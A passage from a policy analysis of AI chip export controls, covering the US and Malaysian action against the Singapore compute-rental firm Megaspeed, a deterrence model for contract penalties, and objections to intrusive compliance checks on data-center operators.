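Avellar and Grunewald stress that their methods detect violations but do not enforce the terms, so any suspicion has to be investigated. A contract can set out the response to each problem in advance. A late report could delay the next shipment, unexplained chip-hours could lead to an audit at the operator's expense, and a confirmed breach could end the customer's account. If the only penalty is cutting off the whole site, the supplier will probably hesitate to use it over a missing form.

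Recent American action against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing from data centers in Southeast Asia, shows how slow the strongest measures can be. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments and dates the first investigation to 2024, when Commerce suspected the company of diverting chips. Officials later inspected the company in person, interviewed its chief executive and opened a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

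Commerce asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025, and a month later NVIDIA put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. Commerce didn't add Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List until November 24, 2026, about 17 months after NVIDIA stopped selling to the company. NVIDIA could act quickly because it didn't need proof of a violation to decline an order.

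Supporters of controls think the listing is too weak. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, complained that Commerce had left out a designation that extends American controls to more foreign-made goods. He argued that the listing would therefore barely affect Megaspeed's supply of NVIDIA processors, most of which come from Taiwan. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips, and a listed company's license applications face a presumption of denial, which is harsher than the ordinary license requirement for Malaysia. If so, the missing designation matters mainly for less advanced chips.

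None of this stops chips that are already running. Malaysia went further than Washington could alone. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry had the national investment agency tell data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven listed companies. A supplier that wants this kind of suspension should specify in the original contract who will carry it out and by when, and ask the host state to agree not to block it.

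NVIDIA can also withdraw official partner status from partners that do not join Fleet Intelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. An operator that loses that status may lose business even if nobody proves a breach.

### When a threat to withdraw loses force

A threat deters an operator that cares only about money if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *G*

where *G* is what the operator gains from the breach, *p* is the chance that someone detects it, *q* is the chance that the supplier then carries out its threat, and *L* is what the operator would lose. Suppose the operator of the 20,000-chip site has 2,000 idle chips and rents them secretly to a forbidden customer at $2 an hour. It gains about $35 million a year. Suppose also that being refused its next order would cost it $100 million.

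| Situation | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| The supplier always carries out its threat | 35% |
| The supplier carries it out half the time | 70% |
| The operator can buy most of what it needs elsewhere, so it loses only $40 million | 88% |
| Both weaknesses at once | No chance of detection is high enough |

A supplier is less willing to punish a breach when it depends on the customer or the customer's government. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. On the day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the November rule, Trump also said that selling less advanced chips was "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal,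 Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. BIS says it wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. An operator can reasonably guess that a government trying both to restrict access and to promote its technology will sometimes leave a breach unpunished. Countries that host foreign bases have a similar problem when the user of the base is also the ally that defends them.

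The operator has less to lose if it can buy comparable chips elsewhere. For now that seems hard, because many Chinese AI companies still prefer NVIDIA's chips to domestic ones, according to Tom's Hardware. Malaysia's government has also decided that it has too much to lose. Its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" in an interview carried by The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, investing about 60 billion ringgit, compared with about 38 billion from China.

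Operators may weigh a breach differently from their government. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* cites industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may have bought electricity far in advance and reserved half of it for Chinese clients. If they can't replace those clients, they will owe penalties for power they never use. For these operators, *G* includes the losses they avoid by breaking the term, so a threat that would deter them if their data centers were full may not be enough when half the capacity is empty.

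### Objections to intrusive checks

China's government objects on grounds of sovereignty. Its foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it interferes in China's trade with other countries. The usual reply is that a country that dislikes the terms can decline the American goods they come with. That would be a good answer if a country that declined lost only the chips, but BIS has also threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, which could hurt exporters unrelated to computing.

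A better reply is to let the host state do the checking and give it the information it needs. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to follow the American rule but said he had seen no evidence that tenants had illegally re-exported chips. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that he wanted the shipping manifests first and said, "We cannot simply accuse." Singapore's authorities said they had received "limited information or assistance" from American counterparts in a 2025 investigation that included Megaspeed. If Washington wants hosts to investigate, its agreements with them should also require it to share sales records and the grounds for its suspicions.

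Operators also object that the checks would expose trade secrets. Malaysia's trade ministry does not yet have details of data centers' Chinese customers, which Royce Tan finds understandable because operators never had to disclose them and most have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. He wants a secure channel that would let the authorities identify affected sites without exposing commercial information. Malaysia has already narrowed its plan and will require operators to declare only the GPUs that American export controls cover.

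Effective checks are not always intrusive, which partly answers this objection. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks based on signal delay as highly effective and not invasive, and on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive. They suggest using delay checks all the time and sending inspectors only when something looks wrong. For customer limits, a report can consist of a parent company's name and a number of chips. The objection still holds for terms about purpose, because the evidence of purpose is the customer's own work.

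The cost of checking compliance is separate from the cost of the restriction itself. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that the American curbs could reduce Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. Its worst case assumes six months of disruption at data centers and delays to a quarter of the capacity under construction. Audits would account for little of that loss, since even an expensive program would cost a tiny fraction of the price of the chips. Operators will notice the cost of legal work more. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects them to need a reliable way to measure computing across all their customers and to renegotiate contracts. A small operator would pay almost as much for this as a large one, which is a reason to set the reporting threshold well above a handful of servers.

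The last objection is that strict terms will drive customers to other suppliers. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding, and the former project manager thought that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the Remote Access Security Act, argues that controls on physical exports alone leave China "a real tool to sidestep" them. If he is right, the controls are meant to prevent some of the business that would be lost.

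Because the November rule applies worldwide, a Chinese developer gains nothing by moving its rental from Johor to Frankfurt, which answers part of the objection. It can still move to a provider that uses Chinese chips, where no American supplier can demand a report. How many customers do so will depend on how good those chips become and how burdensome the terms are for customers who have done nothing wrong. Customers have less reason to leave a supplier that checks only chip locations, parent companies and monthly totals than one that asks to read their work.
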